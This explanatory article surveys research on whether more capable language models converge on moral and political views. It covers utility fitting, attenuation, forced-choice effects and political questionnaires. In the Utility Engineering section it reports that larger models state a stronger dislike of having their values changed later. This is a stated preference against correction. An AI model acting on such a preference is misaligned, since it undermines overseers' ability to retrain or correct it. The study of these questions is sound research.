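# Do more capable language models converge on particular moral and political views?

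## What it would mean for capable models to converge

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. Because people ask chatbots about abortion, taxes and the treatment of animals, researchers have begun to give the models opinion polls, political quizzes and moral dilemmas and compare their answers. Some report that as models get larger and reason better, their moral and political answers grow more alike, and often more liberal.

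If the pattern holds up, it bears on how intelligence relates to goals in general. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued for the orthogonality thesis, which holds that an agent's intelligence places almost no limit, in principle, on what its final goals could be. If minds kept arriving at the same values as they became more intelligent, that would count somewhat against the thesis. The thesis could still be true, though, because it is about what is possible in principle rather than what usually happens.

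### From text predictor to assistant

*Large language model psychometrics* (Ye, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes the two phases in which developers make a model. During pre-training, an automatic procedure adjusts the model's parameters so that it gets better at predicting the next word in a huge body of text from books, articles and websites. Parameters are the adjustable numbers, usually billions of them, that determine how the model responds to any given input. Nobody labels the text or marks any opinion in it as right. The result is a base model, which continues a text in some likely way. If the text asks whether the rich should pay more tax, the model might continue with an answer, a second survey question or a heated forum argument.

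Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. Developers show it example answers, collect judgements about which of two answers is better, and adjust its parameters so that it gives more of the answers people prefer. The result is an instruction-tuned model, which is the kind the public normally uses. This phase involves explicit value judgements, since somebody has to decide what a good answer to the tax question looks like and whether it should take a side.

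Pretraining and post-training can leave a model with different views. *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen, 2026) compares the base and post-trained versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B on a questionnaire about whether the world is good, safe, enticing and alive. The base model scored within the human range on three of the four measures, and the post-trained version scored below that range on the same three. A claim about Llama's views therefore needs to specify which version it describes.

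### How researchers read views off answers

Researchers have to infer a model's views from its answers, since it has no voting record. They turn each survey question into a prompt with lettered options, then record which option the model picks or the probability it assigns to each letter. Many studies use forced choice, a format with no neutral option. In *Utility Engineering*, for example, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) describe two states of the world, ask which one the model would prefer, and tell it to reply with only "A" or "B". They present the options in both orders. They also repeat each question many times, because a model picks its words partly by chance and may answer differently on another run.

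The answers, converted to numbers, form the model's value profile, a list with one score per question or topic. Researchers compare two profiles by distance, correlation, or cosine similarity, which shows whether two lists of numbers point in the same direction, regardless of how large the numbers are. The choice of measure matters because noise can affect distance and correlation in opposite ways. The answer format matters too. Ye and colleagues cite several studies in which models took one position on a value or political question under forced choice and another when they could write freely.

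### Four claims that travel together

The claim that capable models converge can mean four things, and people can easily cite evidence for one as support for another.

Coherence is a property of a single model's preferences. If a model prefers outcome A to B, B to C, and C to A, its preferences form a cycle, and no ranking can describe them. A model that chose at random would produce such a cycle in a quarter of all triples, while a coherent model produces very few. Coherence doesn't limit what a model prefers, so two perfectly coherent models can disagree about every pair of outcomes, as when one ranks them A, B, C and the other C, B, A.

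Models converge when their value profiles become more similar to one another as capability rises. A directional shift is movement towards a particular position, such as the libertarian left. Models may also come closer to people, which researchers measure by their distance from a human baseline, the average answers of some human sample.

A toy example keeps these apart. Take a left-right axis with the human mean at 0 and negative numbers to the left. Two small models score −2 and +4. Two large ones score −6 and −5. The gap between models has fallen from 6 to 1, so they have converged. Their average position has moved from +1 to −5.5, a large shift to the left. And their average distance from people has gone up, from 3 to 5.5. Somebody who heard only that AI models are coming to agree might well picture them coming to agree with the public, and would be wrong. Other large pairs would tell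 other stories:

| Models | Scores | Gap between models | Average position | Average distance from people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small pair | −2, +4 | 6 | +1 | 3 |
| Large pair in the example | −6, −5 | 1 | −5.5 | 5.5 |
| Large pair that converges without a shift | 0, +2 | 2 | +1 | 1 |
| Large pair that shifts without converging | −8, −2 | 6 | −5 | 5 |

Models that come very close to the human mean must also end up close to one another, because the gap between two models cannot exceed the sum of their distances from that mean. But models can agree with each other at a point on the axis far from the human mean.

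Real data show a pattern similar to the toy example. In *Do LLMs Have Values?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared 106 models with about 95,000 respondents to the World Values Survey, an international poll. They found that the advanced models clustered tightly at the edge of the space that people occupy. Most models were farther from their nearest country than any two countries were from each other.

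Real profiles also have many dimensions, and models can agree on some but not others. The eight models that Lopez-Sola and colleagues tested agreed on about half of 119 worldview positions. All eight described the political order as unjust, but only the two Chinese models, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3 235B, endorsed collectivism.

### What counts as more capable

Researchers measure capability by parameter count, by benchmark score (often on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge), by release date, or by whether a model runs in thinking mode, where it writes out extended reasoning before answering. These measures capture different things. Parameter count measures a model's size, but a large model can perform poorly if it was trained on too little text. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) notes that prediction improves smoothly when developers increase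 parameters, data and computation together in the right ratios. Models with different release dates also differ in other ways, including how recent their training text and post-training methods are. Switching on thinking mode usually leaves the parameters unchanged and only increases the amount of computation the model uses to answer a question.

Measures of capability tend to rise together, since a new flagship model is likely to be bigger, score higher and reason at greater length than the one before it. If agreement between models rises with MMLU score, it probably rises in much the same way with release date, and a chart of either trend would not show which factor explains the agreement. *Incoherent Values?* (2026) points out a further complication, which is that small models are sometimes trained on the output of large ones, a practice called distillation, and may get their views from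 them. The same paper found more consistent preferences in the mid-sized GPT-5.4 Mini than in the full-sized GPT-5.4.

### Four rival explanations

If models do look more alike as they improve, one possible reason is that better reasoning leads to better answers. Good mathematicians agree about theorems because they can follow the proofs, and if some moral and political views have better support than others, good reasoners might come to agree about those as well. If so, a model should move towards the common view when it reasons for longer, and models with quite different training should still reach the same views. It should also be hard, or at least costly, to build a very capable model with other views.

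Shared training data is at first sight a more likely explanation. Developers train on much of the same internet text, and a larger model may reproduce the leanings of that text more faithfully. Mazeika and colleagues suspect that this explains their own results. They argue by analogy with internal representations, the patterns of numbers a network uses to encode a sentence or a picture. Earlier work had found that these representations become more alike as networks get larger.

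That analogy is now somewhat weaker. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that common similarity scores rise with the width and depth of the networks even when their representations are unrelated. Correcting for this largely removed the convergence on global measures, but agreement about which items are close neighbours remained.

If training data causes models' values to converge, base models should show this convergence before any post-training, and training on different text should change it. Agreement among models would then be weak evidence about ethics. Lopez-Sola and colleagues warn that models with common data and training recipes "are not independent draws", so agreement among eight such models is much weaker evidence than agreement among eight independent witnesses.

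Developers' goals in post-training might instead cause the convergence. Companies all want an assistant that is helpful, polite and unlikely to attract bad publicity, so they reward similar behaviour. Zhang and colleagues attribute the tight cluster they found to current alignment practice, meaning the effort to make models behave as their developers intend. However, comparing finished models cannot by itself rule out pretraining data as the cause. If they are right, convergence should be weak or absent in base models, appear with post-training, and break down wherever a developer has different goals.

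Capability could play a part in the data and post-training explanations without itself favouring any view. A larger model may learn what its training teaches more thoroughly. Capable models would then agree only as long as their training taught them the same things.

It may also be that the models' views stay the same and only the measurements change. Small models answer partly at random, larger ones perhaps less so, and a drop in random answers can look like a change in views.

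### How noise can imitate convergence

This effect is called attenuation. Suppose a model's settled views would score −6 on the left-right axis, but it answers some questions at random, and random answers average 0. Its measured score is 0.3 × −6 = −1.8 when 70% of its answers are random, and 0.9 × −6 = −5.4 when 10% are. A chart of these scores would show the model moving left, and away from the public if people also average 0, even though its views have not changed.

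This kind of shrinkage cannot move a score across the midpoint, so the small model at +4 in the toy example is not a left-wing model whose score has merely shrunk, although on a short test a left-wing model might score +4 by chance. Shrinkage also pulls scores together. Two models with settled scores of −6 and −5 would score −1.8 and −1.5 if 70% of their answers were random, a gap of 0.3, and −5.4 and −4.5 if 10% were, a gap of 0.9. Measured by distance, these two models look less alike when fewer of their answers are random.

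Correlation behaves the other way. The standard formula is:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of one profile × reliability of the other)

Reliability here is the share of the variation in a model's scores that does not come from random error, so it runs from 0 to 1. If two models have a true correlation of 0.9 and each profile has a reliability of 0.3, the observed correlation is 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27. If each profile has a reliability of 0.9, the observed correlation is 0.81. If one has a reliability of 0.3 and the other 0.9, it is about 0.47. So if more capable models have more reliable profiles, a grid of models ordered from weakest to strongest will show observed correlations rising steadily towards the capable corner, even when every pair has the same true correlation. Mazeika and colleagues present their evidence of convergence as a grid of cosine similarities, which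 random error lowers in much the same way, so readers need to know how reliable each model's profile was.

Differences in reliability this large do occur. Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023), in *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*, gave personality questionnaires to 18 models and computed Cronbach's alpha, which measures how consistent the answers to related questions are and has a maximum of 1. For PaLM 62B, a Google base model with 62 billion parameters, alpha ranged from −0.55 to 0.67. Instruction-tuned versions of the same size averaged in the mid to high 0.90s. Reliability rose with size among the instruction-tuned models but not among the base models. These figures come from personality tests whose prompts assigned the models a variety of biographies, so they should not be used directly in the formula for political views, but they do suggest that a jump from 0.3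 to 0.9 is realistic.

A large model can still be unreliable on questions about values, though. In *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, Nguyen and Ahmad (2026) put ten questions from international value surveys to twelve models, varying the random seed and the wording of the instructions. In 42% of the usable model-question pairs, the noise from those two sources exceeded the spread between models. This was true on six of the ten questions for OpenAI's GPT-4o, an older model but still one of the most capable of the twelve. Nguyen and Ahmad add the two kinds of noise together, a strict method that raises the 42% figure, but the GPT-4o result is hard to reconcile with a simple account in which greater capability makes answers more consistent.

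A researcher who has measured the reliabilities can reverse the formula, dividing 0.27 by 0.3 to recover the true correlation of 0.9. The correction is less trustworthy when reliability is low. If the researcher had estimated both reliabilities at 0.2, the corrected correlation would have been 1.35, which is impossible because a correlation can't exceed 1.

The formula also assumes that the two models' errors are independent, and sometimes they aren't. Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, asked 43 models American census questions and found that those with a few billion parameters or fewer strongly favoured whichever option was labelled "A". Two such models would agree almost perfectly because of this shared bias, whatever the options said. When the researchers shuffled the options, base models of every size answered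 almost uniformly at random. Census questions are admittedly an odd test for language models, since they ask about things a model doesn't have, such as a sex or health insurance.

Running the same test again does not expose an error like the preference for "A". *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) explains that scores can be reproducible and still invalid. If a large model learned in post-training to pick the most agreeable-sounding option, its reliability would be close to 1, and the correction for attenuation would change almost nothing. It would also agree closely with every other model that had learned the same habit. To detect the habit, researchers have to change the question, either by reversing its wording or by removing the options and letting the model write its own answer.

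## Experiments on whether models' preferences grow alike

Much of the argument about convergence goes back to *Utility Engineering*, a February 2025 paper from the Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit. Mazeika and colleagues tested whether the many separate choices one model makes were consistent with each other, and whether different models made the same choices. The more capable models were more consistent, and their choices were more alike. Other researchers have since repeated parts of the work with newer models, other tasks and other answer formats.

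### Turning choices into utilities

The researchers wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes. Some are about the model itself, such as receiving a kayak or becoming a fry cook at McDonald's. Others are about the world, such as an asteroid devastating the Earth, global poverty falling by 10%, or Japan granting citizenship to some AIs. 18 open-source and 5 proprietary models had to choose between two outcomes at a time. The researchers presented each pair in both orders and usually asked each prompt ten times. The 500 outcomes make 124,750 pairs, so they asked about only some. After each round, a program picked the next pairs from outcomes that it had rarely compared and that seemed about equally attractive to the model.

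They then converted the choices into utilities, numbers that stand for how much a model wants each outcome. For this they used a Thurstonian model, named after the psychologist Louis Thurstone. It assumes that the utility of an outcome varies a little each time someone asks, following a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², and that the model picks whichever outcome has the higher utility at that moment. The probability that it prefers x to y is then:

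P(x preferred to y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability. Φ(0) is 0.5, Φ(1) is about 0.84 and Φ(2) is about 0.98. So the further apart two means are, the more predictable the choice is.

Suppose a model chooses between the fall in poverty and the kayak 20 times, and picks the fall in poverty 18 times, or 0.90 of the time. Between the kayak and the McDonald's job, it picks the kayak 15 times out of 20, or 0.75 of the time. To simplify the arithmetic, we give every outcome a variance of 1, as *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) also does, which makes the denominator √2. Φ reaches 0.90 at 1.28, so the utility of the fall in poverty is 1.28 × √2 ≈ 1.81 above the kayak's. Φ reaches 0.75 at 0.67, so the kayak's utility is 0.67 × √2 ≈ 0.95 above the job's. Only the gaps matter, so we can set the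 kayak at 0, which makes the three utilities 1.81, 0 and −0.95.

These numbers also predict how the model will choose between the fall in poverty and the job, a pair it has not yet been asked about. Their utilities differ by 2.76, and Φ(2.76/√2) is about 0.97, so the model should pick the fall in poverty 19 or 20 times out of 20. If it does, one scale describes all three choices. If it instead picks the job 12 times out of 20, its preferences form a cycle that no single scale can describe, and the fitting procedure returns the numbers that make the observed choices most probable. With 500 outcomes, the result is a list of 500 utilities, which is the model's value profile.

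### Coherence

In the largest models that Mazeika and colleagues tested, fewer than 1% of triples formed a cycle, compared with a quarter if choices were random. Larger models also chose more decisively, and a single list of utilities predicted more of the choices the researchers had held back. When asked open questions, such as which painting they would save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60% of the time.

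The absence of cycles is a fairly weak sign of values, though, because a model that always picked the longer description would never produce a cycle. Utilities also may not motivate a model the way a person's wishes do. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, fitted sensible utilities, in which saving more lives almost always ranked above saving fewer. But they found no reliable effect when they used models' preferences as an incentive to work harder.

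*AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) offered 20 models a choice between two tasks and had them start on the one they picked, so the choice had a small consequence. When the tasks were questions from the website Quora, more capable models had fewer preference cycles (a correlation of −0.67). Leaving out six models that strongly favoured one answer position weakened the correlation only to −0.60. For a set of professional tasks, however, leaving out such models weakened it to −0.25, which with 13 models is indistinguishable from chance. Some of the incoherence of weak models therefore seems to come from favouring answer "A" or "B" regardless of the task.

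*Incoherent Values?* uses a harder test. It takes 100 of the original outcomes, with seven versions of each ranging from least to most desirable, and compares every version with 30 fixed statements. A coherent model should never choose a better version less often than a worse one. With thinking mode off, the smallest GPT-5.4 model met this standard in 25% of cases, the middle one in 54% and the largest in 41%. Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller and older model, met it in 60%.

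This counts against a simple rise in coherence with scale, but a model that chooses all seven versions equally often also passes the test, because its rate never falls. Claude Opus 4.6 had one of the highest scores, at 76%, and its choices barely changed from one version to the next. So a high score can also mean that a model's choices depended little on how good the outcome was.

### Convergence

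Mazeika and colleagues tested whether models agreed with each other by computing the cosine similarity between the utilities of every pair of models. Similarity was substantially higher between more capable models, as measured by MMLU score. They also compared each model with the four models nearest to it in MMLU score and measured how much their utilities for each outcome varied. This variation fell as capability rose. Both trends held across model families.

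It is less clear what the models agree about. Most people would rather receive a kayak than see an asteroid devastate the Earth, and a list with many such outcomes will produce high similarities even between models that disagree about everything controversial. Suppose uncontroversial outcomes account for 90% of the variation in utilities, and two models agree perfectly about them. The models' overall correlation is then 0.9 if their views on the remaining outcomes are unrelated, and 0.8 if those views are exactly opposite.

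More capable models may also have more similar preferences simply because they understand the descriptions of outcomes better. A very small model may rank outcomes oddly because it has misunderstood the descriptions. As models learn to read them properly, they will come to agree that asteroid impacts are bad, and their profiles will grow more similar without any change in what we would normally call moral or political views.

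Wang and colleagues found that agreement between models varied a good deal with the kind of choice. Across ten types of question, the typical correlation between two models' rankings was 0.79. All 20 models tended to avoid questions that asked for an ethical judgement. For professional tasks, the correlations were mostly around 0.5 to 0.6, and a few pairs of models hardly agreed. When the models could write about anything, 84% of the essays were contemplative in tone. When the models had tools and free time, they chose different activities. GPT 5.4 read astronomy news, while Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro drew mathematical pictures.

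### American policies and a citizen assembly

Mazeika and colleagues ran a separate experiment on politics. They wrote 150 proposals for US policy on subjects such as health care, education and immigration, and measured each model's utilities in the same way. For comparison, they had Llama 3.3 70B answer as more than 30 politicians and party averages. They then plotted the profiles in two dimensions using principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which profiles differ most. The main direction separated left from right, and most of the models were close together. The researchers connect this with earlier reports that models lean left.

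The map shows that current models cluster, but not that they cluster more tightly as they improve. It may also make the cluster look tighter than it is. The politicians disagree strongly along the left-right line, so they largely determine the axes, and the map may hide disagreements between models that run in other directions. The politicians' positions on the map also come from a language model's impressions of them.

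The researchers then tried to move a model's values, which they call utility control. Their target was a citizen assembly, a body of randomly chosen citizens who deliberate on a public question. They simulated one with Llama 3.3 70B, which played six citizens for each question. The profiles came from US census data, with party membership split evenly between Democrats and Republicans. If a share p of the citizens preferred option A, training penalised the model by:

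−p log P(A) − (1 − p) log P(B)

where P(A) and P(B) are the model's own probabilities of giving each answer. The penalty is smallest when P(A) equals p, so the model learns to be as divided as the citizens were. A second penalty kept its internal states on ordinary text close to what they had been, in order to preserve its general abilities.

They applied this to Llama 3.1 8B, using about 10,000 questions. The model's agreement with the assembly's majority on new questions rose from 73.2% to 90.6%, and it became visibly less biased on the political map. The new questions paired outcomes from the same pool as the training questions, so the 90.6% is better evidence of agreement on new combinations of outcomes than on new subjects.

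This retraining was quick and took few resources, whereas one might expect it to be difficult if good reasoning held models to a particular set of values. But the model was small, and the experiment doesn't show whether a much more capable one could be retrained as easily. In the same paper, larger models expressed a stronger dislike of outcomes in which their values would later change, though the researchers had no evidence that current models act on this stated preference.

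### Is shared training data the cause?

This experiment cannot test Mazeika and colleagues' suspicion about overlapping pre-training text, because every model they list is a chat model, which has also been through post-training. A proper test would compare base models of increasing size.

There is little evidence of this kind. *How much of a measured AI preference is the model* (Hung, 2026) asked eight models about 15 outcomes concerning AI welfare, such as shutdown and loss of memory. Two of the models, Llama 3.1 70B Instruct and Hermes 3, have the same base model but different post-training. Their preference profiles correlated at only 0.05, while Llama's correlated at 0.60 with that of DeepSeek, which shares no weights with it. This is only weak evidence that post-training determines a model's profile, because Hermes's profile may be noise. Hermes gave usable answers to only 37% of the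 prompts and correlated weakly with every other model too.

*Incoherent Values?* includes one base model, GLM-4.5. It passed the test of the seven versions in only 10% of cases, compared with 79.5% for the post-trained version with thinking off. But in 99 of the 100 sets, the quality of an outcome helped predict the base model's choices, so it seems to have had rough preferences, though less orderly ones than the post-trained version. Some of the gap may come from the scoring. The researchers read the base model's preferences from its probabilities, where the slightest dip counts as a failure. The other models tended to pick the same answer every time, which hides small dips.

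Mazeika and colleagues also appeal to an analogy with models' internal representations. The best-known claim that these grow more alike is the Platonic representation hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. According to *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), the hypothesis is that models approach a common statistical picture of the world as they become more capable, even if their architectures or training data differ, and even if one learns from images and another from text.

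The Platonic hypothesis offers somewhat awkward support for an explanation based on shared data, because it says models should converge even when their data differ, since all the data come from one world. For values, the counterpart of that world could be the opinions of the people who write most of the text, or moral facts, if there are any. Under Mazeika and colleagues' more modest hypothesis, models should converge only where their training text overlaps.

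The evidence for the Platonic hypothesis has also shrunk. After the correction by Gröger and colleagues, models still agreed on which items were close neighbours, but not on how close they were. This kind of agreement would not obviously carry over to values. For example, two models can represent a carbon tax and a fuel duty as similar policies even if one model favours both and the other opposes both.

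In *Utility Engineering*, the same internal representations produced very different values when only the prompt changed. Llama 3.3 70B's profiles when answering as Bernie Sanders and as Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez correlated at 0.98, while its profiles as Sanders and as Donald Trump correlated at 0.13. Models with different internal representations can also give the same outputs. *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (2026) constructs two models that always give the same output, although the geometry of their hidden layers correlates at −0.21.

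### How much of the rise could be noise?

If small models answer more randomly, their measured correlations will be lower (attenuation), which alone could make similarity appear to rise with capability. For measured similarity to rise from, say, 0.20 among the weakest models to 0.80 among the strongest while the true correlation stayed at 0.85, the reliability of the models' answers would have to rise from 0.24 to 0.94.

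Noise is probably not a problem for strong models. When Mazeika and colleagues varied the randomness setting for GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, the resulting utilities correlated above 0.99. If other strong models are equally steady, they really do agree with each other, at least on questions in this format. It is still uncertain whether weaker models agree less.

Asking repeatedly removes a lot of noise from weak models too. If one set of answers has reliability ρ, the average of K sets has a reliability of:

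Kρ / (1 + (K − 1)ρ)

With ρ = 0.1, averaging 20 sets gives 2/2.9, or about 0.69. For the average to stay as low as 0.24, a single set would need a reliability below 0.02, which means almost entirely random answers. That could be true of the very smallest models, with around half a billion parameters, but it is harder to believe of the models in the middle. A model that always answers "A" also ends up with no measurable preferences once the researchers average over both orders. These numbers do not rule out noise, but they suggest that it exaggerates the rise at the bottom of the grid more than it creates the rise as a whole.

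The falling spread between neighbouring models may not be separate evidence from the rising correlation. If the researchers rescaled every profile to have the same overall spread, the average squared difference between two profiles is 2(1 − r), where r is their correlation. This difference falls whenever the correlation rises, whatever the reason. The utilities in the paper run from about −3 to 3, as one would expect after such rescaling.

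One check on noise requires no estimate of reliability. If noise were the only difference between weak and strong models, a weak model would agree more with a strong model than with another weak one, because only one of the two profiles being compared would be noisy. But Wang and colleagues found that, for professional tasks, weak models tended to agree more with other weak models, and strong models with other strong ones, even after adjusting for the habit of favouring one answer position. So the two groups seem to have had partly different preferences for these tasks, perhaps because of different training.

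A corrected grid would need at least two separate batches of answers from every model, with different wordings, to measure how reliable each profile is. Researchers would then compare one model's first batch with another model's second, so that quirks of a particular batch do not inflate the measured agreement. This inflation can be small. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026), which compares how small models represent true and false sentences, reports an inflation of 0.035 for one pair of models.

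Dividing by the reliabilities is riskier. In *Measured or Real?*, Li and Ni (2026) applied the standard correction to two measures of how difficult images are for a network to classify. For 70 of 100 classes of image, the corrected correlations were above 1 in size, which is impossible. They recommend correcting only when both reliabilities are clearly above zero, and then dividing by the upper end of their plausible range. In simulations with 500 items, this more than halved the error. Applying their advice to the convergence grid would probably mean leaving out the smallest models, and the trend among the rest could be much flatter. Reporting controversial outcomes separately from those about kayaks and asteroids would also help.

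### Changing the question

Mazeika and colleagues checked whether superficial changes affected their results. They translated the questions into other languages, added typing errors, reworded the prompts, relabelled the options and put long software logs before the questions. The utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini stayed highly correlated across these changes, but every version still required the model to choose one of the options.

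A model forced to choose between two options can't answer that it is indifferent. When asked whether it would prefer $3,000 or a car, GPT-4o answered "A" whichever option was labelled "A". It chose $10,000 over the car in both orders, and the car over $1,000 in both orders. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that the model expresses indifference by always answering "A". Averaging over the two orders turns these answers into an even split between the options.

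*Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) re-examined a striking result from *Utility Engineering*, that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. The researchers asked GPT-4o to compare saving a person from one country with saving a person from another, for every pair of 11 countries. On a four-point scale with no middle option, GPT-4o favoured some countries over others. On a five-point scale that included "No preference", it chose "No preference" every time.

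Both results can be right. Thurstonian utilities reflect how consistently a model chooses, not how strong its preferences are, so a faint preference that breaks every tie in the same direction will look like a strong one. GPT-4o may also have learned in post-training to deny ranking lives by nationality, and the forced choices may reveal the ranking it denies. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, and it covers only one model and one topic. It is also weak evidence against convergence itself. If every capable model chose "No preference", they would still converge, but on the view that lives are equal.

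The rest of the paper is harder to reconcile with convergence, because it shows how far trivial changes in the way a question is asked can move the answers. Khan and colleagues gave five leading models of the time 180 questions from international opinion surveys, and reversed the order of the answers or asked for the text of an answer instead of its number. The models' answers often shifted by more than the typical difference between countries. In a hiring exercise, models compared cover letters written in different cultural styles, and some of their preferences changed considerably when they had to give a short explanation before the rating.

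In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) kept the forced choice but had five models compare 50 outcomes both with no context and while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. The models' overall rankings were very similar across contexts, with an average correlation of 0.96, but 61% of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two contexts. For a typical pair of outcomes, the rate at which a model would trade one for the other was about 2.5 times as high in one context as in another.

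The outcomes that changed most in ranking involved animals, human lives and the model's own survival, which people also disagree about. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most capable of the five models, was the most sensitive to context, and Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest, was the least sensitive. When the context was a school essay, Claude ranked preventing an AI from modifying itself above saving one person's life for six of the seven world regions where that person might live, but it did so for none of them when given no context. A grid of similarities measured without context may therefore describe only one of several sets of preferences that each capable model can produce.

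Hung also compared forced choice with quite different methods. In one, a model collects points but has to accept more and more of an unwelcome outcome to get them, and the researcher records where it stops. Averaged over the models, the two methods' rankings of the 15 outcomes correlated at 0.01 when numbers described the intensity and at −0.29 when words did. 88% of the differences between models depended on the method. Hung concedes that a wording error in the verbal version could account for the negative figure.

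However, the same data can also be used to argue that the models agree. Hung's analysis separates the part of the ranking that all the models share from the part specific to each model, counting only what stays consistent across methods. The shared part accounts for 17.9% of all the variation in the scores and the model-specific part for 2.7%. This implies a correlation of about 17.9 / (17.9 + 2.7) = 0.87 between two models after removing noise and the effects of method. The figure is rough because two of the five methods were near duplicates, and it covers only the five models that answered nearly every question. All five are recent and capable, so it cannot show whether weaker models would have agreed less.

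## Political tests given to models of different sizes

The political map in *Utility Engineering* does not show whether models' political views shift as the models get bigger. Researchers have tested this by giving small and large versions of the same model a political questionnaire, mainly the Political Compass Test, a popular online quiz, or questionnaires that help voters choose a party. Some found larger models further to the left and others found little difference, and the results depend heavily on the test.

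### How answers become a position

The Political Compass Test has 62 propositions, such as "the freer the market, the freer the people", about the economy, personal and social values, religion, sex, and the respondent's country and the world. Respondents answer each with "strongly disagree", "disagree", "agree" or "strongly agree", with no neutral option. The result is a point on two axes, economic (left to right) and social (libertarian to authoritarian). *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) found 12 papers that had used the test on language models by February 2024. Löhr, Yuan and Färber have since given it to eight prominent models in *The Hidden Bias*.

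*Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues, 2025) used a scoring program that others had reverse-engineered from the test's website. The program gives each answer a weight, then adds up the weights for 17 propositions to get an economic total and for the other 45 to get a social total. It divides the economic total by 8 and the social total by 19.5, and includes a fixed starting value for each axis (0.38 for economic and 2.41 for social). Both coordinates run from −10 to 10.

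The economic score has a range of 20 points and is based on 17 propositions, so one proposition can move it by about 1.2 points on average, compared with 0.4 for a social proposition. A few changed answers about the economy can therefore visibly shift a model's position. Random answers may not average 0, because of the starting values and the unequal weights.

Voting-advice questionnaires compare a respondent with real parties instead. The best known in Germany is the Wahl-O-Mat, which the Federal Agency for Civic Education publishes before every major election. The parties and the user respond to the same 38 statements with "yes", "neutral" or "no". If these count as 0, 1 and 2, the user's agreement with a party is the average over all statements of:

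1 − ½ × |party's answer − user's answer|

Identical answers earn 1, opposite answers earn 0, and a neutral answer set against a "yes" or "no" earns ½.

Exler, Schutera and colleagues (2025), in *Large Means Left*, turned these figures into a single left-right score. They gave each of five parties in the German parliament a share of imaginary seats based on how much the model agreed with it. They then placed the parties in their seating order, with Die Linke at −1, the SPD at −0.5, the Greens at 0, the CDU/CSU at 0.5 and the AfD at 1, and averaged the positions of all the seats. For example, if a model agrees with the parties, in that order, on 70%, 65%, 65%, 50% and 40% of the statements, and seats are proportional to agreement, the average is (−70 − 32.5 + 0 + 25 + 40) / 290 = −0.13, or 13% to the left.

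### Evidence that larger models are further left

Every model that Exler and colleagues tested leaned left, and the larger ones leaned further. The average score for left lean was 9% for models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, 14% for those with 32 billion, and 22% for the largest. The models' order by score matched their order by size.

A score of 22% is a stronger lean than it may seem, because every party gets some seats, which compresses the scale. A model that gave exactly the same answers as Die Linke, and so agreed with the other four parties on, say, 65%, 70%, 40% and 35% of the statements, would score only 25% to the left.

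Model size had a larger effect than anything else in the study. Newer Llama models scored about 3 percentage points further left than older ones of similar size, and switching between German and English changed a model's score by 3.5 points on average. Language affected some models more than others. Simplescaling S1, a model built for extended reasoning, gave 21 neutral answers in German and none in English.

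The study compares only a handful of models, though, and they differ in more than size. The two largest were Llamas, while the two in the middle, S1 and DeepSeek R1, came from other developers who had trained them to reason at length. Comparing small and large Llamas avoids this problem, but random answers could still make the small models look more centrist than they are. A model that picked all its answers at random would agree with every party about half the time and score close to 0.

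The researchers suspect that the lean comes from training data. One of them, Luca Rettenberger, had worked on an earlier Wahl-O-Mat study that also found models closer to left-wing parties. He gave Communications of the ACM a different explanation, saying that developers train models to be as uncontroversial as possible and that right-leaning views are often more contentious.

Gurgurov and colleagues tested more model families in many more languages. They gave the Political Compass Test to seven instruction-tuned models: Llama 3.1 with 8 and 70 billion parameters, Qwen 3 with 8, 14 and 32 billion, and Aya Expanse with 8 and 32 billion. Each model took the test in 14 languages, with 11 wordings of the instruction before each proposition. In all three families, the larger models were further towards the libertarian left. The difference was clearest for Aya Expanse. The small version's results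 fell in several quadrants, depending on the language, while the large version's results clustered tightly on the libertarian left in nearly every language.

Slovenian, Turkish, Polish and Persian fit the pattern less well. In Turkish, the small Aya model was firmly on the authoritarian right, and the large one moved towards the centre but not far beyond it. The larger Llama was also closest to the centre in Turkish and Slovenian. In English, the large models were among the furthest to the libertarian left. If better reasoning led models towards one set of political views, it is not obvious why the effect would be stronger in English than in Turkish. Differences in the training text for each language could explain this more easily, although the quality of the translated instructions may also matter.

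Attenuation could affect these results too. The smaller Llama often failed to give a usable answer in Russian and Spanish, while the larger one failed much less often. But the Qwen models almost always answered and showed the same trend.

Among the 14 languages, the number of pairs with significantly different social scores rose from 28 of 91 for the small Aya model to 53 for the large one. Gurgurov and colleagues suggest that larger models develop more finely differentiated political positions across languages. However, a significance test also detects more differences when a model's answers vary less from one wording to the next, even if the scores for different languages are no further apart.

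### Steering a model to the left or right

Gurgurov and colleagues also changed a model's political leaning without retraining it. They fed liberal and conservative texts to Llama 3.1 8B and recorded the activity of its attention heads, the components that control how much each earlier word influences the next. For some heads, a simple classifier could identify the kind of text from this activity with up to 90% accuracy. The researchers computed a direction for each head by subtracting its average activity on conservative texts from its average on liberal texts. They then shifted the activity of 256 heads, a quarter of the total, along or against these directions while the model answered the test questions.

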